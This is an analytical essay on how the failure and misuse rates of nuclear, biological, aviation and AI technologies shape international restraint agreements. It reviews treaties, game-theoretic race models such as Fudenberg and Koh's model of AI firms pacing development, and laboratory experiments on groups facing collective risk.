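# How failure and misuse rates of dangerous technologies shape international restraint agreements

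## What failure, misuse and restraint mean here

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union began to cap their long-range nuclear weapons by treaty. The last cap, in the US-Russian New START treaty, lapsed on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this left no treaty limit on such weapons for the first time since 1972. A more modest agreement of 1971 has outlasted all the caps. In it the two governments promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and to tell each other at once about any unexplained nuclear incident. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed it as in force in January 2020, and Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, still describe its duties in the present tense. The same split between reducing nuclear risks and limiting weapons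 appeared in November 2026, when the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen. They pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable, but announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The accident agreement may have survived because a nuclear accident threatens both sides, or because neither country has to give up any warheads under it. The contrast alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same uncertainty applies to agreements on germs, aircraft, landmines and artificial intelligence. The general question is how far states' willingness to limit a dangerous technology depends on how often they expect it to fail by accident or be misused on purpose.

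### Failure and misuse

A technology's failure rate is how often it causes harm that nobody intended, through malfunction, accident, false alarm or escape. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite falsely detected American missiles. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed while making dangerously low passes over an American aircraft carrier off Norway. Alberque and colleagues think the crash nearly set off a conflict.

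The misuse rate is how often people who hold or obtain a technology deliberately use it to cause a forbidden harm. An officer who launches a missile without orders is misusing it, and so is a government that uses civil nuclear technology to make bombs. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that annual inspections of the country's declared facilities had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties. Other examples of misuse are the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 and the hijacking of airliners to use as weapons on 11 September of that year.

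Some events are hard to classify as failure or misuse. If a commander orders a strike because radar falsely shows an attack, the order is deliberate, but the event counts as a failure because a false alarm caused it. Sabotage counts as misuse because the saboteur intends harm. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a Washington think tank's report on how militaries lose control of new technologies, instead groups sabotage with accidents, because the owner loses control in both cases.

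Misuse, unlike failure, also depends on what the rules prohibit. An anthrax leak is a failure regardless of the law. A state that stockpiled anthrax for war in 1960 broke no general treaty against stockpiling, but doing the same today would be misuse.

The unit used to measure failure also matters. Airlines count accidents per flight, while researchers who study nuclear war usually estimate the chance of war per year. If the accident rate per flight halves while the number of flights triples, flying becomes safer for each passenger, but the total number of accidents rises by 50 percent. A government worried about crashes on its territory will look at the total.

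### Restraint agreements and verification

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states, binding or not, to forgo, cap or regulate the development, possession or use of a technology. Examples include the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. States can also show restraint without an agreement. Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, reported that Russia promised to observe the expired limits for as long as Washington did. That promise would become an agreement only if the United States accepted it.

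Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, with safeguards that combine accounting, inspection and surveillance to check that no state diverts material to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the United States rejected a protocol that would have added verification to it. In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise the safety of their airlines. Any verifier can mistakenly accuse a state that complies or clear one that cheats.

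### Where the harm falls

A high failure rate gives a government different reasons to act depending on who is harmed when the technology fails. When a submarine sinks with its crew, only the country operating it suffers the loss. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the damage was in the rival's territory. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can harm both countries. A shared risk is a danger like this one, which threatens rivals as well as the state that creates it. Failures can also harm third parties. In 1954, fallout from an American nuclear test at Bikini reached the people of nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

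An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose two rivals each hold a weapon that is worth 10 units a year to its owner and has a probability *p* per year of a failure that does 200 units of damage. Each government counts only its own losses.

| Who bears the damage | When a state gives the weapon up alone | When an agreement is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The user | *p* above 5% | Never |
| User and rival, half each | *p* above 10% | *p* between 5% and 10% |
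| The rival | Never | *p* above 5% |
| Third parties | Never | Neither rival wants one at any *p* |

If the user bears all the damage, it weighs a benefit of 10 against an expected loss of 200*p* and gives up the weapon without a treaty once *p* passes 5%. If the damage is split, a state that disarms alone saves only 100*p*, its half of the harm from its own weapon, while each state saves 200*p* if both disarm. Between 5% and 10%, each does better by keeping its weapon whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither had one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement can get both to disarm when separate decisions would not. Above 10%, each state would disarm without an agreement, so a rising failure rate can first make an agreement worth having and later make it unnecessary.

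If all the harm from a weapon's failures falls on the owner's rival, the dilemma persists however often the weapon fails. The owner spares itself no harm by giving the weapon up alone, and it is still tempted to cheat after a treaty. When only outsiders are harmed, the failure rate gives neither rival a reason to stop, so pressure has to come from the victims, other governments or the rivals' own publics.

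In the example, the weapon is worth the same whether or not the rival has one. Weapons are usually worth most against an opponent who lacks them. A state therefore loses more by disarming alone, and less by disarming together with its rival, than in the example, so the range in which an agreement is needed widens at both ends.

A threat of retaliation may deter deliberate misuse, but it cannot prevent an accident. CNAS argues that American military superiority may deter attacks but also prompts other countries to acquire the same technologies, often with less money and lower safety standards. Pathogens, computer viruses or radiation that a rival releases by accident could then harm the United States as well. CNAS therefore concludes that the United States should help its opponents keep control of their own technologies.

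### Probability, size, knowledge and belief

The calculation uses a known *p* and a fixed amount of damage. Governments rarely have either, and discussions of a technology's "risk" tend to conflate four separate things.

The probability of harm and its size are separate quantities. A thousand accidents a year that each kill one person, and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills a million, both come to a thousand expected deaths a year, but they pose different problems for a negotiator. Frequent small accidents steadily produce statistics and victims with grievances. The rare catastrophe has about a nine-in-ten chance of not happening in a century, so a government that ignores the risk will probably never be proved wrong.

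Failure and misuse rates are better known for some technologies than for others. Civil aviation has a long accident record, but CNAS argues that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control of new military technologies. One government may take the lack of a good estimate as a reason for caution, while another may take it as a reason to carry on.

It also matters whether governments believe the estimate, and their belief can change when the underlying rate does not. Alberque and colleagues describe American and Soviet disarmament proposals as largely symbolic from the end of the Second World War until the standoff over Berlin and the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 broke the impasse. By June 1963 the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. Their missiles and radars had probably not become much less reliable in those eight months, but their leaders had been badly frightened.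 A study that finds agreements following accidents may therefore be measuring the effect of fear more than the effect of the failure rate.

### Kinds of agreement

Restraint takes several forms, and a given failure or misuse rate may favour one form but not another. A ban forbids making or having a thing. A numerical cap allows it up to a limit. New START, for example, let each side deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. A rule of use forbids certain acts but not possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of gas and germs in war but allowed states to stockpile them. A safety standard prescribes how to build or operate the technology. A notification duty requires a state to tell others what it is about to do or what has gone wrong. Under a US-Soviet agreement of 1988, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile.

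A duty to announce missile tests is the obvious remedy for false alarms, because the other side then knows that the missile on its screens is a test. This works equally well with 1,500 warheads or 5,000, whereas a cap on warheads does little to stop a radar from misreading a flock of birds. Notification is almost useless against misuse, since people planning a forbidden attack do not announce it. A ban or a cap leaves fewer weapons to steal or fire without orders, but someone has to check that the weapons are gone.

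Reference works classify these forms separately. The *Table of Arms Control, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Instruments and Regimes* from GCSP, a Geneva policy centre, lists the 1971 accident agreement under confidence- and security-building measures. These are exchanges of information meant to reduce suspicion, usually without inspection.

Modest forms of restraint have lasted better. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it stopped inspections and data exchanges, but the Congressional Research Service records that both governments said they would keep notifying each other of missile launches. Alberque and colleagues find more generally that narrow, clearly defined notification agreements between two states have endured, while broad and intrusive schemes have often failed. A planned US-Russian centre for exchanging launch data, for example, failed because of disputes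 over missile defence and trust.

Notification agreements require little of states and are easier to conclude than treaties, so they are not proof that a fear of accidents sustains agreements. The United States entered the 1963 hotline agreement without a vote in Congress, whereas a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* describes ratification as difficult even in the best years of arms control.

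The main agreements in the three fields are these, with the year in which states signed them or opened them for signature.

| Agreement | Kind | What the parties undertake | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | | | |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Ban | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ban for most, duties for all | States without nuclear weapons do not acquire them; the five recognised nuclear powers pursue disarmament | In force |
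| Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | Notification, safety | The US and USSR guard against accidental use and report incidents | In force in 2020 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Cap | The US and USSR freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers | Expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Cap | The US and USSR limit their missile defences | US withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ban | The US and USSR destroy ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range | Lapsed in 2019 |
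| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Notification | The US and USSR give notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | In force |
| START I, 1991 | Cap | The US and USSR reduce long-range nuclear forces | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ban | No nuclear explosions anywhere | Not in force |
| New START, 2010 | Cap | The US and Russia limit deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Expired in 2026 |
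| Nuclear Ban Treaty, 2017 | Ban | No development, production or possession of nuclear weapons | In force, without the US |
| **Biological** | | | |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Rule of use | No use of poison gas or germs in war | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Ban | No development, production or stockpiling of germs or toxins for war | In force |
| **Aviation** | | | |
| Chicago Convention, 1944 | Safety standard | States follow common rules for civil flight, set through ICAO | In force |
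| Hague Convention, 1970 | Rule of use | States prosecute or extradite hijackers | In force |
| Montreal Convention, 1971 | Rule of use | States prosecute or extradite those who sabotage aircraft | In force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rule of use, notification | US and Soviet ships and aircraft avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other | In force in 2020 |
| Chicago Convention amendment, 1984 | Rule of use | States refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight | In force |

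### Three rival answers

There are three competing accounts of how a high failure or misuse rate affects the chances of agreement. The first is that it makes agreement more likely. When the harm is shared, each side benefits if the other is more careful, so more frequent failures give both more to gain from a deal. The second is that it makes agreement less likely. If accidents are common, a state that cheats can pass off a violation as an accident, and an honest state that has an accident can be accused of cheating. Governments that foresee this will hesitate to sign. The third is that the rate matters little compared with a weapon's value in war and how easily outsiders can inspect it. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a historical essay, gives some support to the third account by arguing that states negotiate for military advantage as well as for stability or disarmament. One of its examples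 is the naval limits between the world wars, when Britain and the United States held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own.

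## What formal models predict when a technology endangers both rivals

### A worked example

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to develop a technology that could ruin them both. In this illustrative example, each gets a payoff of 100 if both hold back. If only one develops it, that state gets 130 and the other gets 70. If both develop it, neither gains an edge and each gets 95. Each developer also has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that leaves both states with nothing, and the two risks are independent. The disaster could come from a failure of the technology or from misuse that hurts both sides, such as terrorists stealing and using it.

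| Own choice | Payoff if the rival restrains | Payoff if the rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 100 | 70(1 − *p*) |
| Develop | 130(1 − *p*) | 95(1 − *p*)² |

If the rival holds back, developing is the better choice when 130(1 − *p*) is more than 100, which means *p* is below 23.1%. If the rival develops, developing is still the better choice when 95(1 − *p*)² is more than 70(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below 26.3%.

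| *p* | Lone developer gets | State left behind gets | Each gets if both develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104 | 56 | 60.8 |
| 25% | 97.5 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| 30% | 91 | 49 | 46.6 |

Below 23.1%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, both develop and end up with 60.8 each and a 36% chance of disaster, when they could have had 100 each if neither developed. In this range, a promise of restraint will hold only if a state that breaks it is penalized.

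Between 23.1% and 26.3%, the two rivals are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to do what the other does. At 25%, a state that breaks a mutual restraint sees its payoff fall from 100 to 97.5, so an agreement is self-enforcing. But a state that drops out of a race alone also loses, with its payoff falling from 53.4 to 52.5. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. A negotiator has to persuade each side to expect restraint from the other, which is a different task from designing penalties.

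Above 26.3%, each state restrains itself whatever its rival does, and a treaty adds nothing.

A higher failure rate therefore helps restraint in this example, but the coordination range is narrow and sensitive to the assumed values. If mutual development is worth 90 instead of 95, the 26.3% cut-off drops to 22.2%. At failure rates between 22.2% and 23.1%, each state would then want to develop only if the other did not, and each would try to make the other back down.

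The independence of the two risks matters even more. If the danger lies in the technology itself, the chance of disaster is *p* whether one state develops it or both do. Each state in a race then gets an expected 95(1 − *p*), and a state that drops out alone gets 70(1 − *p*), so staying in is better at every *p* below 100%. At 90%, for example, the payoffs are 9.5 and 7. Mutual restraint is also stable above 23.1%, but no level of danger is enough to end a race that has already begun. A state's choice to stay in a race depends on how much risk its own programme adds, which can be small even when the technology is very dangerous.

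### Racing and pacing

Real rivals can speed up, slow down and respond to each other. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe. This safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold.

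In the model, disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold. It can then strike at any time, and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not done so yet. This rate never falls, and may rise, as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*), where α measures how fast a firm's profit grows as it advances, and β how fast its profit shrinks as its rival advances. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

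The two most important patterns of behaviour are racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other advance at *g*, the speed of the safety threshold. If they are moderately above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed, and the leader decides when to slow down and let it catch up.

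Consider two firms that are level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no danger, and each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard may climb as they go. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard, λ: the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth just what it is worth under the actual, changing one. Racing is then worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Comparing the two expressions, pacing is worth at least as much when

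λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival does not slow down in return. These two quantities separate three regions:

- **λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and level firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- **λ between the two:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
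- **λ above (1 − *g*)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

One of their numerical cases uses α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle region. Pacing is then worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, so both firms would rather pace. But if a firm has a small lead and its rival never slows down, it gets 0.340 by letting the rival catch up before racing again and 0.345 by racing on immediately. Neither firm can therefore bring about the outcome they both prefer by slowing down alone. The mathematics does not determine which equilibrium they reach, and experiments on groups facing a shared loss are a better guide to that.

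Only the ratios between these rates matter. If *r* = 3 stands for a discount rate of 5% a year, then a unit of time is 60 years and the effective hazard is 1.5% a year. Doubling α and β doubles both cut-offs, so a technology that is twice as lucrative must be twice as dangerous before pacing is possible. Firms in this model weigh the hazard against the growth they would forgo, so neither danger nor value matters on its own, and the result only partly supports the view that value matters more.

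In this model only the frontier creates danger, much as in the single-risk version of the worked example, where no risk was high enough to stop a race. Here, though, racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard is high, because an equilibrium has to hold from every position, including those in which one firm is ahead. A leader controls the frontier by itself and can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, which neither firm can do alone when the two are exactly level.

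### Secrecy and distrust

In the setup described so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models internal for a fixed period before deploying them. Until deployment, a model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore develop at full speed for that whole period without its rival seeing, and it keeps the lead it gains.

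Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. In between, it survives if the lag is short enough and the hazard never rises past the upper cut-off. With the rates above, the formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.20 at 0.7. A more dangerous technology allows slower detection because the cheater also runs a bigger risk. In this version, as in the single-risk example, evenly matched firms can still get stuck in a race at any hazard.

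Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had studied a more drastic form of restraint, in which a firm that stops can never restart. In their model, danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward and ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which the hazard rate equals the proportional gain in profit from going further, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and want to stop too. A higher hazard makes that point come earlier.

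This reasoning is weaker when a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it does, the rival loses ground and remains exposed to the danger the firm is still creating. In one example, with a hazard rate of 1, *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, endless racing becomes an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. With a hazard rate of 2, the limit rises to 35 units, so greater danger again allows for slower detection.

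Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a reckless type that never stops. Two sensible firms can still both stop, either on a set date or by one stopping first and hoping the other follows. Faster news encourages a firm to stop first, since a sensible rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it less dangerous to cheat on a set date by carrying on until there is proof the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof means running the danger for a long time, so a firm may prefer to stop on the date without proof.

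More transparency can therefore first rule out an early stop and then make one possible again. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is the sensible type. The firms can stop together while news is slow, but once the average delay drops below about 2.3 units of time, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay drops below about 0.56. If this carried over to states, a weak inspection scheme could be worse than none. But with the example's other numbers unchanged, the formulas produce this reversal only when each firm sees between about a 7% and a 12% chance that the other is sensible. The result also assumes that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so could support an early stop.

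They also consider a danger that persists after both sides stop. A freeze on building nuclear weapons, for example, leaves existing ones that can still go off by accident. This persistence reverses the effect of a higher hazard. If the hazard rises by the same amount at every level of capability, the race lasts longer, because the firms have less of a future to protect and so lose less by taking a little extra risk. The speed at which further development increases the hazard restrains them, but a constant hazard, however severe, does not. In the September model danger also persists during a pause, but safety research eventually catches up, so waiting is still worthwhile. Whether a high failure rate encourages restraint thus depends on whether restraint would end the danger.

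### Rivals who choose how careful to be

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms affect the danger only through how fast they advance. In another family of models, the rivals choose how much care to take, so the failure rate depends partly on the competition. If high failure rates are then observed where there is no agreement, the reason might be that racing causes accidents, not that accidents prevent agreement.

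*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in which each can get ahead by skimping on safety. In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capability, and the team that performs better, after allowing for the slowdown from its precautions, is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) restates the result as a formula in which the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals, up to a maximum of 100%. Enmity runs from zero to one and measures how much a team loses if its opponent wins safely. With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.09 gives 10%. If the teams are level, both abandon safety entirely.

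*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other. This complicates arms control, in which exchanging information is a standard remedy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this last finding depends on how predictable the race is. They add luck to a model of two states, so better performance raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. When states can see each other's capability, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners on safety. Secrecy is safer if small leads are usually decisive, because the corner-cutting then outweighs the reduced competition, but openness is safer if luck plays a large part, because giving up safety then adds little to a state's chance of winning.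 For one set of parameter values, openness becomes safer when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state less than about a 65% chance of winning. States that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as one of four illustrative cases, one for each combination of secret or open capabilities and small or large gaps. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. Better estimates in 1961 showed that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union 4. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. The case fits the prediction that a state which wrongly thinks it is behind will take risks. The four cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they do not test it because they were selected as examples.

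The model also has a result that counts against the idea that shared risk helps. In the basic version, only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's matter just as much, because both sides run dangerous tests, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. Both sides have a joint reason to be careful, but each also has a reason to leave precautions to the other. When states do not know their own capability and enmity is 0.9, safety effort falls by 45% unless it was already at its maximum.

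*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models when a state deploys a technology before it knows how to use it safely. Two states learn about the technology over time, and one starts ahead. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the contest reduces the loser's utility by the enmity, *e*, which is always below 1.

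A state that is far behind and has only a feeble version usually waits. A lagging state is dangerous when it hates to lose and has a crude version with a decent chance of working. It deploys at once, because it expects to lose if it waits. Catching up would reduce the danger, because the state could then get the same performance more safely. Between less hostile rivals, catching up increases the danger, because the laggard starts taking risks only once it has caught up. Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The prize for winning is enough to make both rivals take risks they would rather avoid.

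More enmity never reduces the danger in this model. For some ranges of the other parameters, nobody deploys an unsafe version if enmity times the chance that a crude version settles the contest is at most twice the disaster risk of the cautious version. This condition is easier to meet when the failure rate is higher and enmity is lower.

### Whether safer technology encourages racing

If danger restrains rivals, reducing it could lead them to race. In the worked example with independent risks, both states restrain themselves when *p* is 30%, but both develop the technology when *p* falls to 20%, raising the chance of disaster from zero to 36%. At a *p* of 5%, the chance is still about 10%.

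Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in their richer model. In one of their cases, enmity is 0.3 and the cautious version has a 5% risk of disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither side deploys it before the technology is fully safe. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it only if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Reducing the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore raises the total danger. Once both sides are using the powerful version, reducing its risk further lowers the total danger. These figures assume that the two states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

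Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict this, since they find that faster safety progress favours pacing. But "safer" can mean two things. It can mean a lower hazard at a given distance above the threshold, which makes recklessness more tolerable. It can also mean that the threshold rises faster, which lets rivals advance further without danger and so reduces what they gain by racing.

The difference shows up in their formulas. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½ as before, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 1.1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. If engineers reduce the hazard to 0.45, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Disaster never happens under pacing, but endless racing is certain to cause it eventually, after 2.2 units of time on average. If the hazard stays at 0.45 but safety research speeds up from *g* = 0.5 to 0.8, the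 cut-offs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing is again an equilibrium and racing is not.

The benefit of faster safety research has limits. When the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, some races remain stable even when safety progresses at nearly the maximum speed of development. Rivals may also still not pace themselves, even if pacing is possible over a wider range.

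So making the technology safer encourages racing only if the danger was holding the rivals back and the improvement is large enough to tempt them but too small to make the technology safe. If they are already racing as fast as they can, making it safer reduces the harm. How often fear of failure has actually held governments back is a historical question.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Rivals can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, models a pact in which the laggard gives up research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. The pact is patterned on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civil nuclear technology. Every period of research carries a chance of a failure that hurts both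 sides, and the side that first reaches a final breakthrough gets a lasting advantage. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

Whether the pact works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without a pact. If they are worth more and the final prize is large, the pact works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical case, both accept the pact only when the gap is two steps, because a laggard one step behind prefers to race and a leader three or more steps ahead sees no need to share.

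Greater expected harm from failures can widen the scope for agreement. A leader that can't be overtaken may share what it knows to stop the laggard from causing accidents that hurt both. CNAS's advice that the United States should help its opponents keep control of their technologies follows a similar logic, but in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gets a promise of restraint in exchange.

Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing knowledge works. Under a cash deal, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader may then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this races while it still can. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks the deal.

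The pact can also survive without good monitoring. In one variation, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if an experiment goes wrong. Some pacts still hold, because secret research costs money and risks a failure that would end the flow of knowledge. The argument that frequent accidents hide cheating applies only when an agreement permits some of the activity that causes them. If a state has promised to do no research at all, any accident is evidence that it broke its word.

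### Agreed dangers, equal rivals and firms

In all of these models the rivals agree on the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how the hazard depends on capability, and Stafford and colleagues assume that both states know each version's chance of causing a disaster. This assumption matters because a high failure rate restrains both rivals only if both believe it is high. Suppose that in the worked example one government believes *p* is 30% and the other believes it is 15%. The worried government restrains itself and the confident one develops. If the worried government is right, the confident one gets 91 and the other 49, so both do worse than the 100 each would have had under mutual restraint.

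The models also tend to give both sides the same stakes, even when one is technically ahead. In the worked example, suppose one state would get 150 from developing alone instead of 130. It is then tempted to do so until *p* reaches 33.3%. At 30% it develops and gets 105, while its rival holds back and gets 49. A payment of slightly more than 5 would buy its restraint, so unequal stakes may call for a bargain in which the two sides do not simply accept the same limits.

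Fudenberg and Koh model competition between firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model a disaster costs a firm only its own profits, and they note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to pace. Governments have more reason to care about those losses, but they may also have more to fear from falling behind. In the worked example with independent risks, suppose the state left behind gets 20 instead of 70 because it fears domination by its rival. Mutual restraint still becomes stable at 23.1%, but mutual development now remains stable until *p* reaches 78.9%. The range in which either outcome is possible grows from 3 to 56 percentage points.

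## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a shared loss

Economists and psychologists have used laboratory games to study whether people facing a shared danger settle on mutual restraint. They give a group money and take it back unless the group pays enough to prevent a disaster. Most of these researchers had climate change in mind, but a government deciding whether to give up a dangerous technology also weighs what it would lose against a risk to everyone.

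### How likely the loss is

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students into groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had paid in €120 by the end, its members kept whatever they had left, and the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

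| Chance of loss if the target is missed | Each player keeps if all pay a fair share | Each expects to keep if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups reached the target more often when the loss was more likely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. At 10%, a fair share cost €20 and prevented an expected loss of only €4, so the groups were better off missing the target. At 50%, players could expect to keep the same amount whether or not they paid. Players clearly gained by cooperating only at 90%, and half of the groups still failed, though narrowly. The players could not talk to each other.

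*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) compared cooperation at two levels of risk. For 28 days, 286 people in Spain played one round a day in groups of six, reshuffled daily. Each player received 100 points, and the group had to give up 300 to be safe. If it gave less, the players had a 60% or 90% chance of losing their remaining points for that day. Players who split the 300 equally each kept 50 points, compared with an expected 40 at the lower risk or 10 at the higher risk if nobody gave anything. Groups reached the target 48% of the time at the lower risk and 75% of the time at the higher one. This is better evidence that a higher failure rate helps cooperation, because groups had something to gain from cooperating at both risks.

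When the risk rose from 60% to 90% after 14 days, contributions immediately jumped to the level of players who had faced 90% from the start, but when it fell, they declined only gradually. The order also seems to have mattered. At 90% risk, groups that had started there reached the target 82% of the time, compared with 67% for groups that had first spent two weeks at 60%, though the two sessions involved different people and were three months apart. If governments behave the same way, restraint they adopt in a frightening period will last for a while after the fear subsides and then weaken.

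Szekely and colleagues attribute the lag to social norms, meaning shared expectations about what people do and ought to do. Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, used a second 28-day experiment to compare behaviour before and after Covid-19. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, reanalysed both experiments and also studied games in Spain and China about sharing a common resource. Across all these games, material payoffs had the least influence on people's choices, and their own sense of what was right tended to have the most. A higher risk may therefore work partly by making people feel obliged to contribute, a different mechanism from the calculations in the formal models.

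### An unknown threshold

Everyone in these games knew how much restraint was enough, but governments often do not know at what point a disaster begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how this threshold uncertainty affects cooperation, with 400 students in 40 groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Each student first proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding. After seeing each other's proposals and pledges, the students chose their actual contributions simultaneously, in a single round.

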